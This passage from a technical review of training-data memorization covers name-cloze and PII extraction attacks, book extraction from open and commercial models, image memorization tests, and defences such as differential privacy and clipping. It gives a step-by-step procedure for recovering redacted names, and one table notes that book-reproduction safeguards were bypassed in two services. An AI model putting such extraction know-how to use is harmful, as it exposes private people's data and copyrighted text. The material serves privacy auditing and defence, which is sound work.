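| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |
| 91 novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| 95 bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 95 English-language works from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |

Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the whole collection, would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right. Rates such as 76% are therefore far higher than anyone could reach from the passages alone. Low rates are easier to reach by chance. Guessing with a 0.6% success rate would get two or more names right in a single book about 12% of the time.

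A model can fill in a high share of the missing names without having memorized that share of the passages. If it recognizes *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from a rabbit or a teapot, it can guess "Alice", which it could have learned from a summary. The fairer baseline is the score from always guessing the most common name in each book. If 60 of a novel's 100 missing names belong to the heroine, a model that just recognizes the novel can score 60% by always giving her name, and only success on the minor characters indicates closer knowledge of the text.

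GPT-4 also did better on more popular books. Its success rate on a book correlated with the number of Google results for short phrases from it, at 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. A model can learn much of a famous novel from quotations on websites, so a high score is poor evidence that the developer trained on a copy of the book. The models' wrong answers were also more likely to be characters from the books on which they scored highest, much as the speech recogniser in the noise-masking experiments reused a small set of names.

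The researchers could confirm one discovery from the test. BERT scored close to zero on nearly every book but correctly filled in 13% of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and the researchers then found the novel in BERT's training data.

*OWL* (2025) ran name clozes in several languages. Success rates were again high for famous titles such as *Of Mice and Men*, and close to zero for less prominent works and for translations the models had not seen. The failure on unseen translations suggests that the models rely on the exact wording and not just on knowledge of the plot, though they may instead be worse at reading those languages.

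### Masked names in court cases and emails

In private data, the missing name usually belongs to someone who isn't famous. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They then tried to restore names that had been blacked out of the training text.

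Simply asking GPT-2 to continue the sentence would ignore the text after the gap. Take their example, "A murder has been committed by ____ and ____ in a bar close to the Rhine". To recover the second name, the attack works as follows:

1. Fill the first gap with a guess from a public BERT-type model.
2. Have the target continue the text before the second gap 64 times, and collect the names it writes.
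3. Put each name into the gap and compute the perplexity of the whole sentence, including the words about the bar.
4. Answer with the name that gives the lowest perplexity.

An attacker with a list of possible names can skip the second step. The table contains the share of names recovered from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights:

| Attack | Court cases | Enron emails | Healthcare reviews |
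|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text before the gap | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Try the names the model writes | 18.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Choose from 500 names | 51.0% | 34.1% | 15.6% |
| Choose from 100 names | 70.1% | 50.5% | 28.3% |

On the Enron emails, the attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates the model had generated, so the attack's main weakness was in finding candidates. Larger models generally leaked more. On the court cases, the second attack recovered 2.3% of names from the smallest GPT-2.

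A model can fill in some blanks without having memorized the answer. In "Hello ____, I like your homepage johndoe.com", for example, the name is in the web address. Lukas and colleagues therefore excluded every name that GPT-2 already got right before fine-tuning. This removes famous people and names given away by obvious clues, but not names the model could learn to guess from other records. Fine-tuning on other Enron emails, for instance, would teach it which names are common at Enron.

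For the same reason, 1% is too low a baseline for choosing among 100 names. The names were drawn at random, so many wouldn't have suited the sentence, and a model that has learned which names are likely in a case from Turkey can rule out most of them. A version trained with differential privacy still chose correctly in 8.3% of the court cases, even though a membership attack on such a model did no better than chance. Lukas and colleagues count this as remaining leakage, but part of it may be educated guessing. Even if all of it were guessing, the 70.1% rate without differential privacy would still be far higher.

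### A reference model trained on the other half

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a control that also allows for what fine-tuning teaches in general. They split the records at random into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each half, with the same settings. For each missing token, they then compute

advantage = log Pr(token | target model) − log Pr(token | reference model)

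Suppose a patient's diagnosis is the missing part. If the model that trained on the patient's record gives the diagnosis a probability of 40% and the other model gives it 5%, the advantage is ln 8, or about 2.1. If both give it 40%, the advantage is zero, because other patients' records were enough to predict it. The method needs only two models, but it can't separate the effect of one record from that of the other records in the same half of the data.

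Researchers also remove the clues in the text. In one experiment, they attached an invented identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of a set of real case reports and trained models to diagnose the patients from these reports. To test memorization, they gave the model only the identifier and asked for the diagnosis. Without the report, the model can't work out the answer from the symptoms. It can still guess a common disease, but the reference model accounts for such guesses.

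Models memorized less when they could work out the answer instead. In another test, models had to produce a job applicant's portal number, which an unstated rule determined from other details in the file. The models learned an easy rule and memorized almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, they linked the numbers to particular applicants. This resembles the canary tests in which models memorized codes only if they couldn't copy them from the input.

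### Recovering books from open-weight models

With novels, the concern is often copyright rather than privacy, and a prefix test can measure how much of the text a model reproduces. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have trained on.

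They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability of the next 50. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one ending whose probability reaches a chosen minimum:

| Model | Book | Minimum 1% | Minimum 10% | Minimum 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
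| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Most models memorized little of most books, and extensive memorization occurred mainly with popular titles in the largest models. Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, so an average over the collection hides the books the model memorized almost completely. Developers' choices also mattered. At a minimum of 0.1%, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.8% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, also of similar size. It isn't known whether those two trained on the same copy of the book.

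The amount of text the tester supplies can greatly change the result. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. High coverage doesn't mean that a user could easily obtain the book, since the tester needs most of the text to run the test. In one extreme case, though, Llama 3.1 70B wrote out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from only its opening words.

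Two controls support these results. In the book examined, Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, completed only widely quoted passages, such as Bible verses. On four books published after their training, the Llama models completed only copyright notices and popular quotations.

### Subtracting what a model can predict anyway

A short ending is much easier to get right by luck than a long one. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this difference using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the model's training. The model completed each passage by choosing the most likely token at every step. They calculated a false positive rate from the later passages, adding one to the number completed correctly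 to allow for the limited sample.

| Length of ending | Training passages completed | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

So about a quarter of the successes on short endings are not evidence of memorization, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. For long endings, the rate to subtract is close to zero. The only later passage the model completed turned out to be in the training data.

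The later passages are an imperfect control because they differ in date from the training passages, a problem the WikiMIA benchmark also has. The true share of lucky completions may therefore be higher than 1.84%.

The researchers applied the same idea to single books. For each book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, they found a later book by the same author and removed its quotations from older works. They used the most predictable ending left in the later book as the threshold. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text was in endings more predictable than this threshold, but only 12.3% was in endings that a user could expect to obtain word for word within 100,000 attempts.

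The gap is so wide because the thresholds are tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Over 50 tokens, 10⁻²¹ is an average probability of 38% per token, which is high for a novel but far too low for the exact passage ever to appear by chance. The 68.5% figure also depends on a single comparison book. Plot summaries and reviews could make a bestseller's text more predictable even if the model was never trained on a copy of the book. But when the researchers raised the threshold 100,000-fold, the share was still 55.6%.

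*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), another study of books, lacked such a control, and its results are disputed. It fine-tuned three commercial-grade models, gave them plot summaries of 81 books and collected 100 continuations for every excerpt. It counted a word as recovered if it was part of a sequence of at least five words that matched any part of the book, and reported coverage of up to 85–90%. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that five words are too few, since a phrase like "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel. The continuations also contained about 100 times as much text as the book, and the summaries followed the order of each excerpt and may have given away some of the wording.

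Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper co-authored the rival measurements and so isn't a neutral critic, but the objection is easy to test by running the same procedure on a novel published after the models were trained. If it "recovered" 60% of that novel, only recovery above 60% could count as memorization.

### Books from commercial models

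Commercial services usually don't reveal the probabilities a tester would need to compute coverage, and they have safeguards against reproducing books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four services the opening of a book in August and September 2025 and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only long, nearly exact passages. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in their best runs:

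| Model | Share recovered | Safeguards bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter. The matches are too long to be plausibly explained by guessing, and after the opening each model had only its own output to work from. But the book was an extreme choice. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two of the books.

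### Images with a missing part

Images raise the same problem as Lehman and colleagues' common diseases, because backgrounds and objects go together. A crop of open water makes a boat or a water bird likely before any memorization comes into it. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested encoders that had learned from photographs without labels. They called it déjà vu memorization when a crop of a training image's background revealed the object that had been in front of it. Their test works like this:

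1. Divide a collection of labelled photographs into sets A, B and a public set, with no image in more than one.
2. Train one encoder on A and another on B, with the same settings and without the labels.
3. Cut a piece of background from an image in A, and have the first encoder find the most similar pictures in the public set.
4. Take the commonest label among those pictures as the guess for the missing object.
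5. Repeat the search with the second encoder, and subtract its success rate.

If the first encoder identified the object in 50 of 100 crops and the second in 30, ordinary links between scenes and objects would account for 30 of the first encoder's correct identifications, and memorization for the other 20. Meehan and colleagues found a clear gap between the two encoders for several training methods. The gap grew with the number of passes over the data but changed little with the size of the training set.

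Training a second encoder is impractical for the largest models, so Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* to estimate how well a background predicts an object. Their overall results were close to those from the two-encoder method. They also found that published models usually memorized less than similar models trained on only part of the data.

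Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested a fill-in-the-blank attack on diffusion models in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They covered the left half of small CIFAR-10 photographs, had a model generate the missing half many times, kept the versions to which the model assigned the highest likelihood, and measured how far these were from the original. They did the same with models that had not been trained on the photograph. The generated halves tended to be closer to the original when the model had been trained on that photograph.

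The second set of models is essential here because a model can often infer one half of a picture from the other. Any good model can continue a blue sky, or complete a lorry seen from the front by mirroring the visible side.

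## Training changes that lower the success of these attacks

Developers can weaken all three types of attack by limiting how much one record can change the weights, removing sensitive material from the training data, or training the model to respond differently to blanks.

### Regularization and early stopping

Memorization resembles overfitting, but the usual remedies for overfitting may not reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested several on the small network that had memorized a nine-digit canary in financial news. Weight decay reduced overtraining when they trained on only a twentieth of the text, but it had no effect on the canary's exposure. In tests of ten models at each of several dropout rates, dropout did not significantly reduce memorization, and rates above 30% made the network worse at predicting text.

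Regularization weakened LiRA on image classifiers, probably because it narrows the overall gap between training and test loss. A single random number in the training data hardly affects that gap, and the network can learn the number only by memorizing it.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues got similar results on language models fine-tuned on student essays and clinical cases. About a dozen regularizers and alternative training objectives barely changed memorization. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out text stops falling, prevented much of it. Lower learning rates and larger training sets also reduced it.

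However, early stopping protects rare details least, because the held-out loss depends mostly on ordinary text. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random secret number. The model memorized these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 examples alone, because the other examples kept the held-out loss falling for several more epochs and the model trained on the secrets again in each one.

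Their own defence, TRAP, penalizes the model's advantage on each token, which is its log-probability minus that of the model trained on the other half of the data. The training loss for a token becomes

−log Pr(token | target) + w × max(0, advantage − t)

Here t is a threshold (usually zero), and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference gives a patient's diagnosis a probability of 5%. With t = 0 and w = 1, training raises the target's probability as usual up to 5%, and then the penalty cancels the incentive to raise it further.

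In the experiment with 20 secrets, TRAP brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss in predictive performance. But the released model learns from only half the data, and the method offers no formal guarantee. The researchers also did not test it against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Differential privacy: clipping plus noise

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about e^ε. The standard method, DP-SGD, modifies the gradients used in each training step. An example's gradient shows how the loss on that example changes with each weight, and its length measures how strongly the example affects the weights overall.

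1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient g for each example.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, using clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry of the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. After the last step, calculate ε for the whole run from σ, the batch size and the number of steps.

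Suppose three training examples have gradients of length 0.5, 0.8 and 20, and the third example contains a secret number. Without clipping, the third gradient dominates the training step. Clipping to a maximum length of C = 1 reduces it to length 1, and the added noise then helps to hide whether that example was used. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) explains that a large C requires more noise, while a very small C distorts the gradients and slows learning.

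If δ is negligible and ε is 2, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most 7.4% of members. If ε is 5, the cap at the same false positive rate is about 99%.

Carlini and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the financial news, with one canary and 100 passes over the text:

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
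| Private | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

An unmemorized canary has an exposure of 2.8 or more about one time in seven, so none of the private models shows clear signs of memorization. Poorer learning alone doesn't explain the low exposures. An ordinary network trained with a less effective optimizer had a test loss of 1.86, worse than any private model in the table, yet its canary had an exposure of 9.5. Private training raised the loss and, in this 2019 implementation, was 10 to 100 times slower.

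Exposure was low even at an ε of a billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The proven bound may be much looser than the actual privacy loss, and the exposure test may miss weaker traces of memorization. The result also suggests that gradient clipping caused most of the reduction in exposure, since the added noise was tiny.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights released in September 2025, was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They used batches of about 518,000 sequences because the noise grows less than proportionally with batch size, so it has less effect in large batches.

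To look for memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages. It never continued with the next 50, even allowing for 10% of edits, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages. These are some of its benchmark scores next to those of an ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
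|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the blog post *VaultGemma* that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The memorization test supports this, but the guarantee alone is weaker, since an ε of 2 still allows one sequence to make an output 7.4 times as likely. The guarantee also covers sequences, not people or documents. The training data could include up to seven copies of a document, and for seven copies of a sequence ε rises to about 14, which allows an output to become more than a million times as likely. A phone number that appears on many web pages has no useful guarantee either. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers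 can tell which data belongs to which user. For speech, that would mean protecting a speaker's 300 recordings together.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy is more common and works on larger models. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has done it with models of several billion weights. How much it reduces the benefit of fine-tuning varies between tasks. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical dialogues lowered perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would cause the same surprise) from 37.3 to 19.9. Private fine-tuning lowered it to between 24.3 and 25.3, about 70% to 75% of the improvement. Jawad and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes, where the base model's perplexity was 52. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 7.7 on the training notes, though part of that drop was memorization. With differential privacy, perplexity was between 27 and 33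 and differed by at most 0.1 between members and non-members.

A direct test of extraction comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, with 1 to 50 copies of each. After three epochs, they gave the model the text before each value and checked whether it wrote the value. They compared ordinary training, clipping without noise, and DP-SGD with an ε of 5:

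| Model | Copies at which at least half the values leaked (ordinary; clipping) | Accuracy on a three-way reasoning task (ordinary; clipping; DP-SGD) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10; 50 | 78.8%; 80.7%; 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10; 20 | 86.5%; 86.3%; 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50; 50 | 74.6%; 78.3%; 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | not reached; not reached | 54.1%; 63.9%; 32.4% |

With DP-SGD, the models revealed none of the values in 9,600 trials, including 960 trials for values with 50 copies. The formal guarantee can't explain this for the repeated values, because 50 copies raise an ε of 5 to 250. The private models may have revealed nothing partly because they learned less of everything. VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Noor and colleagues used a batch of 64 examples in all three conditions, which is very small for DP-SGD. Larger batches would probably improve accuracy, but might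 also let the models learn more of the repeated values.

Private pretraining did not protect data that the researchers added later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of the values that appeared 50 times.

Differentially private models also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for the differentially private VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. The largest GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though it predates the real articles.

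They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on articles about recent AI products. The share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary training, but rose only to 33.8% with an ε of 16 and fell to 31.6% with an ε of 8. The private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one despite getting more facts wrong, so perplexity did not reveal the problem.

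In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without the noise added for differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With differential privacy at an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even when they appeared 60 times per epoch. Differential privacy suppresses useful facts as much as private ones that are equally rare.

### Clipping without noise on speech recognisers

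Adding noise tends to make large speech recognisers too inaccurate, so in 2023 Wang and colleagues tested clipping without noise, using their fast-speech canaries. Clipping each recording's gradient reduced the average exposure to about 1 in both recognisers, the level expected without memorization.

Ordinary training uses only the average gradient of a batch. Per-example clipping requires a separate gradient for every recording, which takes more memory and time. The researchers therefore also tried per-core clipping. Large models train on many processor cores at once, and each core already computes the average gradient of its few recordings, so clipping that average takes almost no extra memory or time.

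| Recogniser | Training | Word error rate | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | Ordinary | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| 300 million weights | Per-example clipping | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| 300 million weights | Per-core clipping | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600 million weights | Ordinary | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| 600 million weights | Per-example clipping | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| 600 million weights | Per-core clipping | 3.87% | 1.96 |

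Per-example clipping slowed the larger model's training by 53%, while per-core clipping hardly affected speed. In their 2024 follow-up, Wang and colleagues found that per-core clipping lowered that model's word error rate on harder recordings from 3.99% to 3.80%. They suggest that per-core clipping limits the influence of extreme outliers, such as very noisy recordings.

Per-core clipping protects less well against repeated recordings. In the follow-up, average exposure was 1.0 for canaries planted up to four times, 1.5 for eight times and 2.1 for sixteen. An unusual recording can also dominate its core's average. If three recordings have gradients of length 1 and a fourth has one of length 40, clipping shrinks the average but leaves it pointing mostly in the fourth recording's direction. Protection also falls as the number of recordings per core grows. If one core held the whole batch, clipping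 would only change the size of the step. The researchers measured exposure with four recordings per core, but some of the voice-search models they reported as more accurate used 8 to 32.

The low exposure may also hide some memorization. For canaries planted up to four times, the recogniser usually wrote nothing. That protects against attackers who see only the transcript, but training may still have changed the probabilities behind it, and a test based on the loss might detect the change.

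Clipping alone gives no formal guarantee because it limits a record's effect without hiding it. Suppose a developer trains a model twice with the same random choices, once with a certain recording and once without it. The final weights will generally differ slightly, and anyone who could reproduce both runs would know which model had used the recording. With added noise, either run could produce either set of weights, and one can calculate how much the recording changes the probability of each.

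Noor and colleagues' results confirm that clipping is unreliable when data repeats often. For LLaMA, clipping kept extraction near zero at 10 copies, compared with 64.4% after ordinary training, but attacks extracted every value that appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3, extraction at 50 copies was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

### Training recognisers to leave gaps blank

Amid and colleagues looked for cheap defences against noise masking. They ruled out DP-SGD because of its cost and because a guarantee for one recording becomes weak for a name that occurs in many. They tried these changes instead:

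- **Name silencing.** Delete every name after a title such as "mister" from the transcripts and replace its sound with silence.
- **Multistyle training.** Mix background noise into a fifth of the recordings and keep the full transcripts.
- **Word dropout.** In every recording, replace one random word with silence and delete it from the transcript.

Each cell below contains the true-name rate and then the any-name rate. The last column is for the harder test recordings:

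| Training | Training recordings, silence | Training recordings, other noises | Test recordings, other noises | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8%; 55.2% | 7.9%; 52.2% | 2.3%; 46.4% | 4.5% |
| Name silencing | 0.0%; 0.5% | 0.0%; 0.7% | 0.0%; 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Multistyle training | 12.2%; 49.4% | 13.5%; 56.6% | 7.4%; 54.2% | 4.4% |
| Word dropout | 0.1%; 1.0% | 11.9%; 56.4% | 6.2%; 47.5% | 4.5% |
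| Word dropout and multistyle training | 0.3%; 1.6% | 5.9%; 21.1% | 2.3%; 17.4% | 4.6% |

Word dropout trains the recogniser to write nothing where the audio is silent. It doesn't remove the names from the model, which still fills gaps containing kitchen noise or music. Multistyle training teaches the model to transcribe words despite noise, which may make it more likely to fill a noisy gap. When the two are combined, some training recordings have noise where a word is missing, so the model also learns to leave some noisy gaps blank.

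After multistyle training, the true-name rate for other noises rose by 5.6 percentage points on training recordings and by 5.1 points on test recordings, which the model had never trained on. Most of the increase may therefore come from better guessing rather than more memorization, although the test set is small. The difference between training and test recordings was 5.6 points with ordinary training and 3.6 with the combined defence, so the combination seems to have reduced memorization only modestly. With podcast noise, it left the number of different names almost unchanged, at 558 instead of 595.

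### Removing names and duplicates

Name silencing worked best, but the developer has to know in advance what is sensitive and how to find it. A filter for names after "mister" won't catch email addresses. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing known secrets but warn that no list covers every format and typing error. They tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on different parts of the data and deleting sentences that the models disagreed on. This missed some secrets, and it can't work reliably if the same secret occurs in both parts.

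Jagielski and colleagues tested similar measures on speech encoders. To remove names, they transcribed the pretraining audio with a recogniser and deleted every recording with a name after a title. To remove duplicates, they deleted recordings containing the most frequently repeated word sequences. They then attacked each encoder with noise, after fine-tuning it on recordings without such names. Each pair of figures is for the "clean" and then the "other" recordings:

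| Change to pretraining | True name | Any name | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6%; 1.5% | 10.8%; 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Names removed | 0%; 0.3% | 10.0%; 12.0% | 4.4% |
| Silence added | 2.9%; 1.3% | 13.5%; 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Multistyle training | 0.4%; 0.4% | 12.7%; 13.6% | 4.6% |
| Silence and multistyle training | 0.1%; 0.3% | 13.8%; 14.8% | 4.0% |
| Repeated three-word sequences removed (35% of data) | 0.6%; 1.1% | 10.4%; 14.1% | 4.0% |
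| Repeated four-word sequences removed (10% of data) | 2.3%; 1.3% | 13.2%; 15.2% | 4.0% |

The few correct answers that remained after removing names probably came from names that the automatic transcription or the filter missed. Names without a title stayed in the data, so the model could still learn them and use them to fill the gaps. None of the measures lowered the any-name rate much.

Multistyle training raised the true-name rate in the recogniser but lowered it in the encoder, so a developer can't assume that a defence that works in one kind of training will work in another. Adding silence alone didn't help the encoder, perhaps because fine-tuning erased what the model had learned about silence.

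Deduplication did little because the most repeated phrases rarely contain names. Deleting 35% of the data removed only 5% of the three-word sequences with names. Deduplication should help more when the sensitive detail itself repeats. Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 values at different frequencies in Gemma-2's training data, and the share they could extract rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten. To benefit, a developer would have to search for repeated phone numbers or addresses, which may occur in different sentences each time.

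### What to test before release, and in what order

A defence against one attack can fail against another. With word dropout, the true-name rate was 0.1% in tests with silence but 11.9% with other noises, so a developer who tested only with silence would miss the higher rate. Membership tests can also miss leakage. On Gemma-3 after ordinary fine-tuning, the window-based membership attack had an AUC of 0.514, close to chance, yet the model revealed 61.7% of the values that appeared 50 times. Across all the models trained without noise, the attack's score hardly predicted which planted values would leak (AUC 0.544), and exposure did only somewhat better (0.689).

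Some tests need preparation before training, so a sensible order is:

1. Remove known sensitive details and duplicates. Hold back a random set of records for comparison. Plant canaries at several frequencies, including some that resemble real data.
2. Train a version without the defence, on a smaller scale if necessary, and run every attack on it. If an attack fails there, its failure on the defended model shows little.
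3. Train the defended model with its final settings, then measure exposure and membership. These tests can find traces too faint for extraction. Use losses as well as transcription errors, and follow Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in scoring the sensitive words themselves with several measures and an untrained model as the baseline.
4. Try to recover real sensitive details. On a recogniser, mask them with silence and several noises. On a language model, sample many continuations. Compare the results with those for held-back records, and report rare and frequently repeated details separately.
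5. If the model has a differential privacy guarantee, check that the lower bound from the canaries doesn't exceed the claimed ε. State whether the guarantee covers a sequence, a recording or a person.
6. Measure accuracy on rare words and facts as well as on average, since an average can hide what the defence cost.
7. Repeat the attacks on the exact version that will ship, and again after any further fine-tuning.
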